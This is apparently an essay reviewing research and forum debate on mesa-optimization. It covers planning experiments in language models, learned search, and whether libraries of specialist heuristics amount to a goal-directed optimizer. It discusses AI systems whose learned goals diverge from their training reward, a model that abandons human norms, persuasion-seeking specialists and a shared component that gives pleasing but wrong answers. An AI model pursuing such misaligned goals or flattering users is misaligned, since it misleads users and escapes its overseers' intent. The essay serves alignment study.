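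Haiku had to write a line that rhymed with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it." At the line break, before it wrote anything, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed these features and added one for "green", which changed how the line ended. Changing the features worked only at the line break, several words before the rhyme. In a sample of 25 poems, adding the feature for a new word made Haiku end its line with that word 70% of the time. Lindsey and colleagues found such features in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their tools missed some or because Haiku doesn't always plan.

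A model could also represent a rhyme word in advance without letting it influence the rest of the line. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) therefore call something planning only if the internal representation of a future word causes the model to write that word (forward planning) and to write earlier words that prepare for it (backward planning).

The simplest test uses sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". A model has to anticipate "accountant" to choose "an" over the more common "a". The test covered Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. The two smallest, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, always chose "a". The largest chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it.

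Hanna and Ameisen found that in the larger models, a feature for "accountant" was active before the article. Disabling such features made "an" less likely, and strengthening them often corrected the models' mistakes. The effect shrank considerably when they blocked the route through other features, so most of it passed through those features rather than directly from "accountant" to "an". They found similar features for choosing between "is" and "are". But separate rules for articles and verbs could produce both results without a common planner.

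Rhymes were harder for the models. The larger Qwen3 models rhymed more than half the time and often identified a rhyme in advance, but they seldom shaped the rest of the line to fit it. When Hanna and Ameisen steered the models toward a chosen word in ordinary prose, they saw some forward and backward planning, and both increased with model size. In *Where's the Plan?* (2026), probes predicted the coming rhyme from the internal state at the line break better in larger Qwen, Gemma and Llama models than in smaller ones. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it.

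Jacopin found no planning at the line break in four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Adding a feature for a rhyming word at that point made the word appear first in the new line in 703 of 720 samples, but had no effect on the rhyme at the end. Since the feature-finding tools might have missed a plan, Jacopin also replaced the model's entire internal state at the line break with the state from a poem that had a different rhyme. The new line ended with the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 cases, compared with 4 without the replacement. The result limits how far the earlier finding about Haiku generalizes but doesn't refute it, since these models are far smaller.

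*What's the plan?* (2026) proposes a way to measure how much a planned rhyme affects the words before it. After steering a model toward a rhyme, researchers delete the last word of the line, remove the previous line and ask the model to fill in the missing word. If the model chooses "trick" more often after "And stood for years, enduring every" than after other lines, the earlier words were leading up to that rhyme.

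The Haiku experiment comes closer to retargeting than the chess experiments, because the researchers changed the representation of the goal and the model wrote toward the new one. But the goal was always the last word of a line. Hanna and Ameisen note that their planning features seem simply to represent the planned word, in any context. A model might have a general tendency to write text that leads up to whichever word is active. It could do this for thousands of words without comparing possible lines, and the tendency would not help it plan a journey or a proof.

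### Gradient descent within a forward pass

According to Taufeeque et al., von Oswald et al. argued in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in transformers* (2023) that transformers solve linear regression problems from the examples in their input, and so optimize the regression error during a forward pass. If a transformer does this by gradient descent, it literally contains a learned optimizer.

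The arithmetic shows why this is possible. In the regression tasks described earlier, with inputs xᵢ and answers yᵢ, one step of gradient descent on half the squared error, starting from w = 0 with step size η, gives

w = η Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ,

so the prediction for a new input x is

w·x = η Σᵢ yᵢ(xᵢ·x).

This is essentially the similarity-weighted sum that Turnbull and Simon used to explain how networks solve new regression tasks. An attention head computes a similar sum, and a simplified head without normalization can compute this one exactly. Later layers can carry out further steps. With the examples (1, 2.5) and (2, 5) and a step size of 0.1, the estimated slope goes from 0 to 1.25, 1.88 and 2.19, approaching 2.5.

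A single step applies a formula and compares no alternatives. The case for calling the process optimization is stronger with several steps, because each layer improves on the previous layer's estimate. Ridge regression gives nearly the same final answer, so to tell the two methods apart, researchers would have to check whether successive layers contain the estimates 1.25, 1.88 and 2.19.

Taufeeque and colleagues object that solving regression problems "doesn't constitute agentic behavior". A more important limitation for the compression argument is that the network always has the same objective, minimizing one kind of error, even when new examples give it a new problem. Training would have to change its weights to make it find the line with the largest error, or the one that passes through the most points.

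### Search in written reasoning

A model that writes out its reasoning can try an approach, notice that it fails and go back, using the same weights at every step. Bush and colleagues mention that DeepSeek-R1, a language model trained to reason mainly by reinforcement learning, learned to correct itself this way. Such text looks like search, but it doesn't alone show which parts of the network produced it. "Wait, that's wrong" could come from one checking procedure that works in algebra, law and programming, or from separate habits for each subject.

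Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a transformer can learn from reward alone to backtrack in a simple setting. The network explores a tree whose layout it isn't given in advance. At each node it can go down to one of k children or back up to the parent. It receives the current node's identity and whether that node is a dead end, and it gets a reward only if it reaches the goal, hidden at the end of one branch. Repeating an action at the same node ends the attempt.

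Their transformer has two attention heads. At each step, the first looks up the actions the transformer has already taken at the current node and lowers their scores. The second responds to the type of node, raising the score for going up at a dead end and favoring going down at an ordinary node.

Suppose a node has three children (the numbers are invented). The second head gives each child a score of 1 and gives going up a score of −3. The first head divides a total penalty of 30 equally among the actions already tried. On arrival, the network almost certainly goes down to one of the children. After it has tried one child, that child's score is −29, so it chooses one of the other two. After it has tried all three, each has a penalty of 10 and a score of −9. Going up now has the highest score, so the network backtracks. Repeating these steps produces depth-first search, which follows each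 branch to its end before trying the next.

Yang, Huang and colleagues show that reinforcement learning can find such weights without examples of successful searches. The network first trains on trees one level deep, where it learns to avoid repeating actions and to leave dead ends. It then trains on trees two levels deep, where it learns to leave a node once it has tried all the node's children. The resulting policy also succeeds on deeper trees. If some branches are more likely to contain the goal and training rewards quick success, the network learns to try those branches first.

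The result supports one part of the compression argument, since two small heads can search trees of any depth when the network runs them repeatedly. But the researchers built much of the solution into the design. They assigned one head to compare node identities and retrieve past actions and the other to read only the node types, and they fixed most of the remaining attention weights at zero. Training had to find the right strengths for these connections but didn't have to discover the division of labor, so an ordinary transformer might find another solution.

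It is also unclear whether this network has an objective of its own. It can find a goal in any location, but only because the environment signals when the network has reached it. The network follows a rule for choosing the next untried branch and doesn't rank the branches by how well they meet a goal it represents. A reasoning model that solves equations would also need a way to recognize a correct answer, and that check might differ between subjects.

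In this setting, reinforcement learning creates the ability to search, because the network has no earlier training. A language model has already trained on text in which people try methods, find mistakes and start again, so reinforcement learning might mainly teach it when to use abilities it already has. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could take the model from before reinforcement learning and activate its own internal signal for backtracking at the right moments. If it then solves the harder problems, it already had the ability. Repeating the test in several subjects, with a signal taken from only one, would also show whether the model uses the same backtracking operation across them.

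### A test for a single retargetable planner

*Searching for Search* suggests looking for a search process that works for any target and a separate mechanism that supplies the target. The experiments on Sokoban, chess and rhymes each cover part of this test. A complete test would have three stages.

The first is to find the parts of a network that plan in one domain and, separately, the representation of the goal. Taufeeque and colleagues have nearly done this for a network that plays Sokoban, in which a few channels mark the targets and others hold the routes.

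The second stage is to change only the goal representation. In Sokoban, researchers could mark an empty square as a target inside the network while leaving the picture of the board unchanged. The plan-extension kernels would probably plan a route for a box to that square, because they already work for targets anywhere on the board. A stricter test would use a different kind of goal, such as lining up the boxes along a wall or keeping them off the targets. The network would need a way to represent that goal, so researchers might have to train it on several kinds of goal and keep some combinations of goals for the test. If it planned for a new combination, they would disable the planning parts and check whether it failed on both old and new goals.

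The third stage is to repeat this in an unrelated domain. For example, if a language model could plan both the end of a poem and a delivery route, researchers would identify the planning parts using only the poems, then test whether the same parts compare possible routes. Damaging those parts should impair performance much more on routes that require planning than on equally long questions that don't. Impaired performance on both poems and routes would not be enough, since many tasks rely on the same large components. Inserting a new destination should also cause the same parts to produce a new route.

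The four designs predict different results:

| Design | A goal of a new kind in the same domain | An unrelated domain |
|---|---|---|
| Separate specialists | The network fails or pursues a familiar goal | Different parts do the work |
| Fixed library | It succeeds only if a stored rule covers the goal | Some components are the same, but no common part compares plans |
| Searched library | It succeeds if the components allow it | The same parts compare plans made of different components |
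| Single general procedure | It succeeds | The same parts do most of the work, using a different model of the environment |

High scores in both domains could not replace this test, because a large enough collection of specialists might also achieve them. Low scores would not rule out a planner, as Leela's overridden checkmates show. Successfully changing the goal would be strong evidence for a retargetable planner, but failing to change it would be weaker evidence against one, because researchers might have found only part of the goal representation, or the network might store its goals in a form that their tools can't detect.

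## Do libraries of specialists undercut the argument or satisfy it?

A fixed library undercuts the compression argument because it is a short policy that reuses its parts without searching. A searched library largely satisfies the argument. Forum writers disagree about which kind a capable network would resemble and how much the answer matters for safety.

### The argument as five premises

Neither the 2019 paper nor Wentworth's restatement sets the argument out formally. One way to do so is:

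1. Training favors policies with short descriptions.
2. Capable systems train on many varied tasks.
3. A short policy for many varied tasks reuses structure across them.
4. The structure it reuses is an optimization procedure, which compares options against an objective.
5. The objective of that procedure governs the system's behavior, including in unfamiliar situations.

If all five are true, training tends to produce a mesa-optimizer whose mesa-objective steers what it does.

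The premise about reuse nearly follows from the two before it, since a policy that shares nothing needs a new specialist for each task. A library that shortens the programs for a wide range of tasks, as DreamCoder's did, supports this premise. But it doesn't prove the fourth premise, because a policy that reuses structure might not be a mesa-optimizer, even though every mesa-optimizer of the kind the argument describes does reuse it.

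This gap could be filled by showing either that a policy that searches would be shorter than any library that performs as well, or that no policy can do well without searching. The first depends on how much wiring, goals and repeated steps add to the length. Hubinger made the second kind of argument in an exchange with his co-author Vladimir Mikulik, which appears in *All of Vlad Mikulik's Comments + Replies*. If every reasonably fast algorithm that comes close to the best policy has to perform some operation f, then a trained network that comes close must perform f itself. Gradient descent can't perform f for the network, because it adjusts the weights only after the network has acted.

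Hubinger was writing about learning. For example, to predict what a person will write next, a model has to work out from the prompt what that person is trying to do. Mikulik accepted the reasoning, provided that something rules out a lookup table filled in during training. If f were search, the same reasoning would establish the fourth premise without appealing to description length. But somebody would first have to show that every fast, successful policy searches. That is plausible for the game in which a hash function scrambles each move, but for ordinary tasks the proof would have to rule out a library of heuristics.

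The fifth premise needs its own support. In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues assume that search gives a system enough structure to have a coherent objective. They consider this reasonable but add that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for one. Leela's chess network shows how the premise can fail, since its look-ahead often favored the right move but its last layers then shifted the output to a safer one.

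### A verdict on each design

The table applies the last three premises to the four designs, with an extra row for a fixed library in which some specialists search.

| Design | Does it reuse structure? | Does it contain an optimization procedure? | Does one objective cover all tasks? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate specialists | No | Only if a specialist searches | No | Conflicts with the argument |
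| Fixed library | Yes | No | No | Undercuts it |
| Fixed library with some searching specialists | Yes | Yes, in certain domains | No | Satisfies a weak version |
| Searched library | Yes | Yes | Only if something fixes the goals | Largely satisfies it |
| Single general procedure | Yes | Yes, if it compares alternatives | Only if something fixes the goals | Satisfies it best |

If a network did well on many varied tasks with specialists that shared nothing, training either had not favored short policies or had favored them too weakly to matter. Developers might still want a similar design. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that building many narrow AI services instead of one general system could make mesa-optimizers less likely while offering the same abilities. That proposal restricts what each system trains on. A single network trained on everything could also develop specialists, but nothing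 would keep them from sharing a planner.

A fixed library of specialists is short, as the argument requires, but it never compares plans. It can still look as if it has a goal. On AXRP, Hubinger cited OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2 at a roughly professional level. He guessed that it had many heuristics, little or no search, and no very coherent mesa-objective, although its behavior was clearly aimed at winning.

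Hubinger and colleagues call this second kind of aim a behavioral objective. They define it as the objective one would recover with perfect inverse reinforcement learning, a method that infers a system's goal from its actions. Every object has a behavioral objective in a trivial sense. For example, a bottle cap maximizes a score that is 1 if it does whatever bottle caps do and 0 otherwise. Finding a behavioral objective in a library therefore doesn't restore the missing premise.

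When a network searches its library of specialists, it compares ways to meet a goal, so the fourth premise is true. Whether the fifth is true depends on where the goals come from. If each prompt supplies a new goal, the search serves whoever wrote the prompt, and the network has no lasting objective of its own.

Daniel Filan, the interviewer on AXRP, asked a similar question about people: whether someone who plans their year, decides to play Go, and then plans their moves has a second optimizer inside the first. Hubinger thought the player was probably using the same machinery for both, so there was "just one optimizer" with different aims at different times. On this account, a system can be a single optimizer even if its goals change, so knowing that it is a single optimizer doesn't help much in predicting what it will pursue next, which is the subject of the fifth premise.

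A single general procedure fits the argument best, but it might solve problems by formula, as Gauss–Jordan elimination does, and then it would not be an optimizer by the 2019 definition. It could also get a different goal from each prompt, as a searched library could.

### Specialists that search in one domain

A network might have a chess specialist that looks ahead, a map specialist that compares routes, and many others that only look things up. The two that search could share components, such as one that picks the larger of two numbers, but they would still have different criteria: winning positions for chess and short routes for maps. The composition rule would classify each task and pass it to the right specialist.

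Mikulik asked Hubinger how he would describe a bag of heuristics that systematically produces unusual results. Hubinger said he probably wouldn't call it a mesa-optimizer unless the heuristics were guiding a planning process. By that test, the chess specialist and the map specialist are both optimizers, but neither has an objective that applies across tasks.

Someone could always write a single objective for a library of specialists, for example "win if the task is chess, and minimize distance if the task is a map". For 50 specialists that each search, this objective would have 50 clauses, so it would be no shorter than a list of the specialists. It also could not be used to predict anything about a task that was not on the list. An objective that really spans tasks would also rank outcomes in a new domain.

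How much such optimizers matter depends on what they optimize. One participant in the forum debates remarked that it makes little difference if a model contains something that minimizes (x² − 2)². That optimizer would find the square root of 2 and stop. The danger comes from objectives about what happens in the world. A specialist's single domain can still be broad, and one that searched for ways to persuade people could do a lot of harm even if it couldn't do unrelated tasks such as playing chess.

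### The case that a library undercuts the argument

In the discussion under the post by Hubinger and colleagues, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah thought that heuristics could reach any level of performance on realistic tasks. The systems he considered plausible would have broad abilities that carry over to fairly new domains, but they would not consist of "two clean parts", a mesa-objective and a set of capabilities. Outside the training distribution, such a system would not be optimizing any single obvious objective. He thought this "undercuts the mesa optimization story" in the paper.

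Shah's main example was people, who don't seem to have one objective. Someone may want a family and later decide that a life of public service would be more fulfilling. He suspected that this messy design was also more efficient than a clean one, and his main reason was that humans and animals seem to have it. He was unsure, and he thought AI developers might build something easier to interpret than evolution did, which would push toward a clean separation.

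He later added that a model that can perform 10¹⁵ operations cannot compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten plans, or even a million, but picking the best of a million supplies only about 20 bits of optimization. Most of the optimization then has to come from whatever generates the candidates, which could be a library of well-tuned components.

According to AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, Shah gave a probability of about 70% that artificial general intelligence would be a mesa-optimizer if it arrived soon through essentially the techniques of the time. He reasoned that gradient descent is a simple and inefficient way to learn, so a system capable of sophisticated learning would need a better method inside it. But he also wrote that it was very unlikely that most powerful AI systems would be optimizers as the 2019 paper defines them. These views are compatible if he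 was using "mesa-optimizer" more loosely in his estimate, to include learned methods of learning that don't explicitly search. So his position counts against premise 4 under the paper's definition, but allows for networks that learn or pursue goals in other ways.

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, offers a different reason to doubt that one objective governs a network. He expects training to produce "contextually activated computations", each of which influences decisions in certain situations. One might be a stored tendency to avoid death, and another might steer plans toward making paperclips in situations like those where paperclips had earned reward. Turner's wider account is known as shard theory, and the computations that carry values are called "shards". On this view, a network could plan well without having a single objective for all its planning, because a different mix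 of shards would be active each time.

Ngo, in *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, objects that shard theory is not even a hypothesis. He thinks it mostly restates a common assumption among machine learning researchers, that neural networks are "just a set of heuristics". Another critic argues that if shards eventually become agents that have beliefs and desires and negotiate with one another, the theory has moved the original problem inside the network and multiplied it. This second criticism has more force here, because a shard that plans toward its own goal is itself an optimizer. Turner's picture therefore counts against a single mesa-objective but not against learned search.

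### The case that a library satisfies the argument

Wentworth guessed that there would be "basically just one" planning subroutine. In the same exchange, he said it might contain heuristics, a way to generate them, stored solutions to subproblems, and ready-made strategies for things that are useful whatever the goal.

If Wentworth is right, we would expect an efficient planner to contain caches, heuristics and shared subroutines, so a researcher who finds them in a network has not found an alternative to a planner. Wentworth supported this with the example of a colleague whose job, over a couple of years, included building a prototype office, finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice, and shipping books abroad in time for Christmas. The colleague probably did not have a separate specialized procedure for each task. Wentworth conceded that most people rely on stored habits most of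 the time and make little use of their ability to plan.

Turner replied that Wentworth's list was roughly what he had meant by contextually activated computations, though they probably differed a little on when and how the subroutines would be independent of any particular goal. So the two may largely agree about what is in the library. They still disagree about whether something in the network can take an arbitrary goal and use the subroutines to pursue it.

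Another commenter pointed out that comparing plans is useful even when most of their quality comes from a good generator. If the quality of candidate plans follows a bell curve, the best of 10 plans averages about 1.5 standard deviations better than a typical one, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. These figures assume that the system judges plans perfectly, but any judgment better than chance gives some benefit. This would create pressure during training to add some search to a good library.

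The weakness of Wentworth's case is that almost any library could pass for the parts of a planner. Stored solutions, for instance, are part of a planner only if something in the network can also plan the solutions that are missing. In a fixed library, gradient descent produced all the solutions during training, and the network only stores them. The parts would look much the same in both cases, so settling the question would require finding a process that combines them to reach a new goal, and the presence of the parts doesn't imply that such a process exists.

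### Heuristics mixed with search

Marius Hobbhahn and his co-authors take a position between these in the forum post *Clarifying mesa-optimization*. They expect "a messy stack of heuristics combined with search-like abilities" instead of a recognizable algorithm such as Monte Carlo tree search. They compare a network to a chess grandmaster who has one second to move. The grandmaster has no time to search through possible moves and relies on intuition shaped by years of slower analysis, so the move approximates the result of a search. With more time, the grandmaster looks ahead a little, skipping steps and ignoring most of the options.

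Their reasons mostly concern the forward pass, including its need for a new copy of every repeated step. A network with n layers that could do only n steps of tree search would probably play better by using heuristics. A network can also work on many partial calculations at once instead of doing one clean step at a time. A commenter thought this last point favored general search, because a network that can do so much at once could reasonably include a copy of a general search step in every layer, especially if it improved performance on many tasks. The reply was that the copies would probably still be a poor use of space, though this was very uncertain.

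*Clarifying mesa-optimization* makes two predictions that bear directly on libraries:

- A network that trains on small optimization problems will not learn the standard algorithms for them. One such problem is the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items within a weight limit.
- A general-purpose model such as GPT-3 will use different circuits to choose moves in chess and in Go, although one tree search algorithm can play both.

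A commenter disagreed about the knapsack problem and expected a network with enough layers to learn the standard step-by-step solution. The reply was that such a result would change the post's view "quite a bit".

The post limits its claims to networks without much recurrence. The Sokoban networks run the same layers repeatedly, so the claims don't cover them, even though they build plans by repeating the same small step, which seems to contradict the general expectation behind these predictions. Leela has no such loop and fits the prediction better, since different attention heads matter in different kinds of position. The contrast supports the reasoning about space more than it supports either side of the wider debate.

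Hobbhahn and his co-authors conclude that mesa-optimization is a matter of degree and will increase gradually as models improve. That may be true of search ability, but better search doesn't automatically bring a shared objective. A model could get steadily better at looking ahead in chess, in Go and in conversation while the circuits for each stayed separate. If their prediction about chess and Go is correct, the mixture they describe resembles a library with several searching specialists and satisfies only the weak version of the argument.

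Another comment under the post predicts a different mixture, in which many value shards call on generally useful circuits, perhaps something like a general problem-solving module. Such a network would have one shared problem-solver and many sources of goals. If the problem-solver compared options, the fourth premise would be true and the fifth false.

### Containing an optimizer and being one

Hubinger and colleagues suggest that learned search could also arise from predicting people. People often optimize, so a system that predicts them has to reason about optimization, and it could probably use the same machinery for its own planning. One commenter doubted this, because a system that can reason about photosynthesis can't photosynthesize. The inference from reasoning to ability is stronger for optimization, because optimizing and reasoning about it are both computations. But the commenter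 also noted that a network may reason about arithmetic in general with different machinery than it uses to work out a particular sum.

Another commenter accepted the shared machinery but questioned the conclusion. They argued that if a policy uses optimization machinery both to predict people and to make plans, some other part of the policy controls its use, so the policy contains an optimizer but isn't one itself. The reply was that the whole arrangement is learned and internal, so the system can use its machinery in any way. The commenter had not disputed this, and maintained that the distinction matters because the paper defines a mesa-optimizer as a whole network.

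Shah later put a sharper version of the question to Wentworth by describing two systems. The first formulates useful subgoals, turns each into a search problem, calls a subroutine resembling A* to solve it, and acts on the result. The second is just A*, running over possible states of the world with one built-in goal. Shah counted only the second as a mesa-optimizer and asked what the first system's mesa-objective would be.

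Wentworth meant the system with the subroutine, and he used recursion to explain his answer. When a planner calls itself on smaller problems, each of those calls has a temporary goal that serves the outermost call. On the drive from Los Angeles to Seattle, one call aims for Sacramento, while the outermost call aims for Seattle, which is the goal to look for. Shah agreed that a trained network could plausibly work this way, but he still expected networks to be closely tuned to their training domains, with search playing a smaller role.

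Whether a system is an optimizer or only contains one therefore depends on its outermost process. If that process is a planner with a goal, calling the planner a subroutine makes little difference, because its goal governs everything below it. If the outermost process is a set of stored rules, the planner is more like the solver in a spreadsheet program, which optimizes whatever formula it receives even though the spreadsheet has no objective.

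Compression gives a clear reason to store only one copy of the planner. Whether it also favors a single overall goal depends on whether the input already states the goal for each task. In the worked example, the general procedure uses 5,000 bits to store separate goals for 100 tasks. If the network could derive all of them from one overall objective that took 500 bits, it would save up to 4,500 bits. But if each prompt states its own goal, the network doesn't have to store any goals, and adding an overall objective would only make its description longer. Prompts for language models usually do state the task. So the argument better explains why a language model might contain a planner than why it would have a goal of its own.

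### What the different conclusions require

Writers on both sides sometimes defend one conclusion with evidence for another. At least three are in play, and they need different things.

| Conclusion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Some learned search exists | One part of the network compares options against a criterion, in any domain |
| One mesa-objective steers behavior everywhere | The same objective directs planning in every domain, and other parts do not override it |
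| The search can be retargeted | The planner reads its goal from a separate place, and works properly when that goal changes |

A single specialist that searches is enough to show that some learned search exists. Two further conclusions, that one objective steers behavior everywhere and that the search can be retargeted, require a procedure that works across domains, but they favor different designs. A planner that accepts any goal has none of its own, so it will pursue one objective everywhere only if something outside it keeps supplying the same goal. A planner with its goal built in would steer behavior reliably but would be hard to retarget.

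Retargeting matters because Wentworth proposed it as a safety method. If researchers could find the planner in a trained network, they could replace its outermost goal with one that people had chosen. Shah had two main objections. First, the method requires a retargetable planner, which he thought the systems that matter would probably lack. Second, changing the goal might not be enough, because the heuristics may be specific to the old one. A route-finder that still estimated distances to the old destination would search in the wrong places. Wentworth again answered with constraint relaxation, along with heuristics that work for many goals.

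Researchers would also have to understand the goal they had found. On AXRP, Filan described a badly written maze program that stores "find the longest path" under the name "my_utility". It passes this to a function named "my_maximizer", which actually minimizes, so the program finds the shortest path. Hubinger said that the program's real objective is the reverse of the one the names suggest, and that someone who could read the names but not the code would be misled. Editing such a planner's goal would have the opposite of the intended effect.

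### Why the absence of a single objective is not enough for safety

Shah said he was predicting what learned systems would look like, not arguing that they would be safe. Messy systems might be more dangerous than the ones in the 2019 paper because they could change their objectives, or safer if people could persuade them to adopt goals like our own. The person he was debating added that a messy system might follow human norms for a long time and then stop, much as someone who has never been very strategic might decide to become so after reading something on the internet. This would be hard to rule out by inspecting a system with no clear objective.

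A network can also learn the wrong goal without any search. Matthew Barnett, who wrote *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?*, proposed a maze game in which an agent earns reward by opening chests and needs a key for each. If keys are scarce in training, going straight to the nearest key is a good strategy. In a maze with many keys and few chests, an agent that still did this would collect far more keys than it could use. A small network can follow this rule in a single forward pass, without comparing plans. Mikulik liked the experiment as a demonstration of misaligned goals, but he noted that such a failure would not automatically be an example of a mesa-optimizer.

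Barnett argued that even people probably don't meet the 2019 definition, and asked why mesa-optimizers should then be the main real-world cases of such failures. Shah likewise asked why it matters whether an agent performs a search internally, when the risk is that its capabilities carry over to new situations but its objective does not. He wanted researchers to test their proposals against any system that pursues the wrong goal in new situations, whatever its internal design. He thought most readers of the 2019 paper worried about a much narrower case, a system with an explicit search algorithm, world model and utility function.

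Mikulik largely agreed, although he had helped write the paper. He was willing to drop the claim that trained agents are optimizers, but he wanted to keep the claim that an agent's own goals will in general differ from the reward it was trained on, however one describes those goals.

Search may still affect how dangerous a model is. One person who replied to *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* thought that all the most worrying models probably do search in some sense, at least as much as people do, and that this could help with safety because researchers might be able to separate such models into pieces. Demski, who drew the distinction between selection and control, suggested that a controller without any internal selection is more likely to behave incoherently in unfamiliar situations, which would make it less likely to pursue a bad goal effectively. He had low confidence in this,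 and thought that coherent controllers with the wrong objective might well appear.

A fixed library has its own risk, because a flaw in a shared component affects every specialist that uses it. Suppose a language model has a component that estimates whether the user will be pleased with an answer, and in training the pleasing answers were usually correct. If the specialists for tutoring, programming and medical questions all rely on it, each will tend to give pleasing answers even when they are wrong. The model's behavior would then appear to serve a single objective across all its tasks, although a researcher who looked inside the model would find no planner and no goal.
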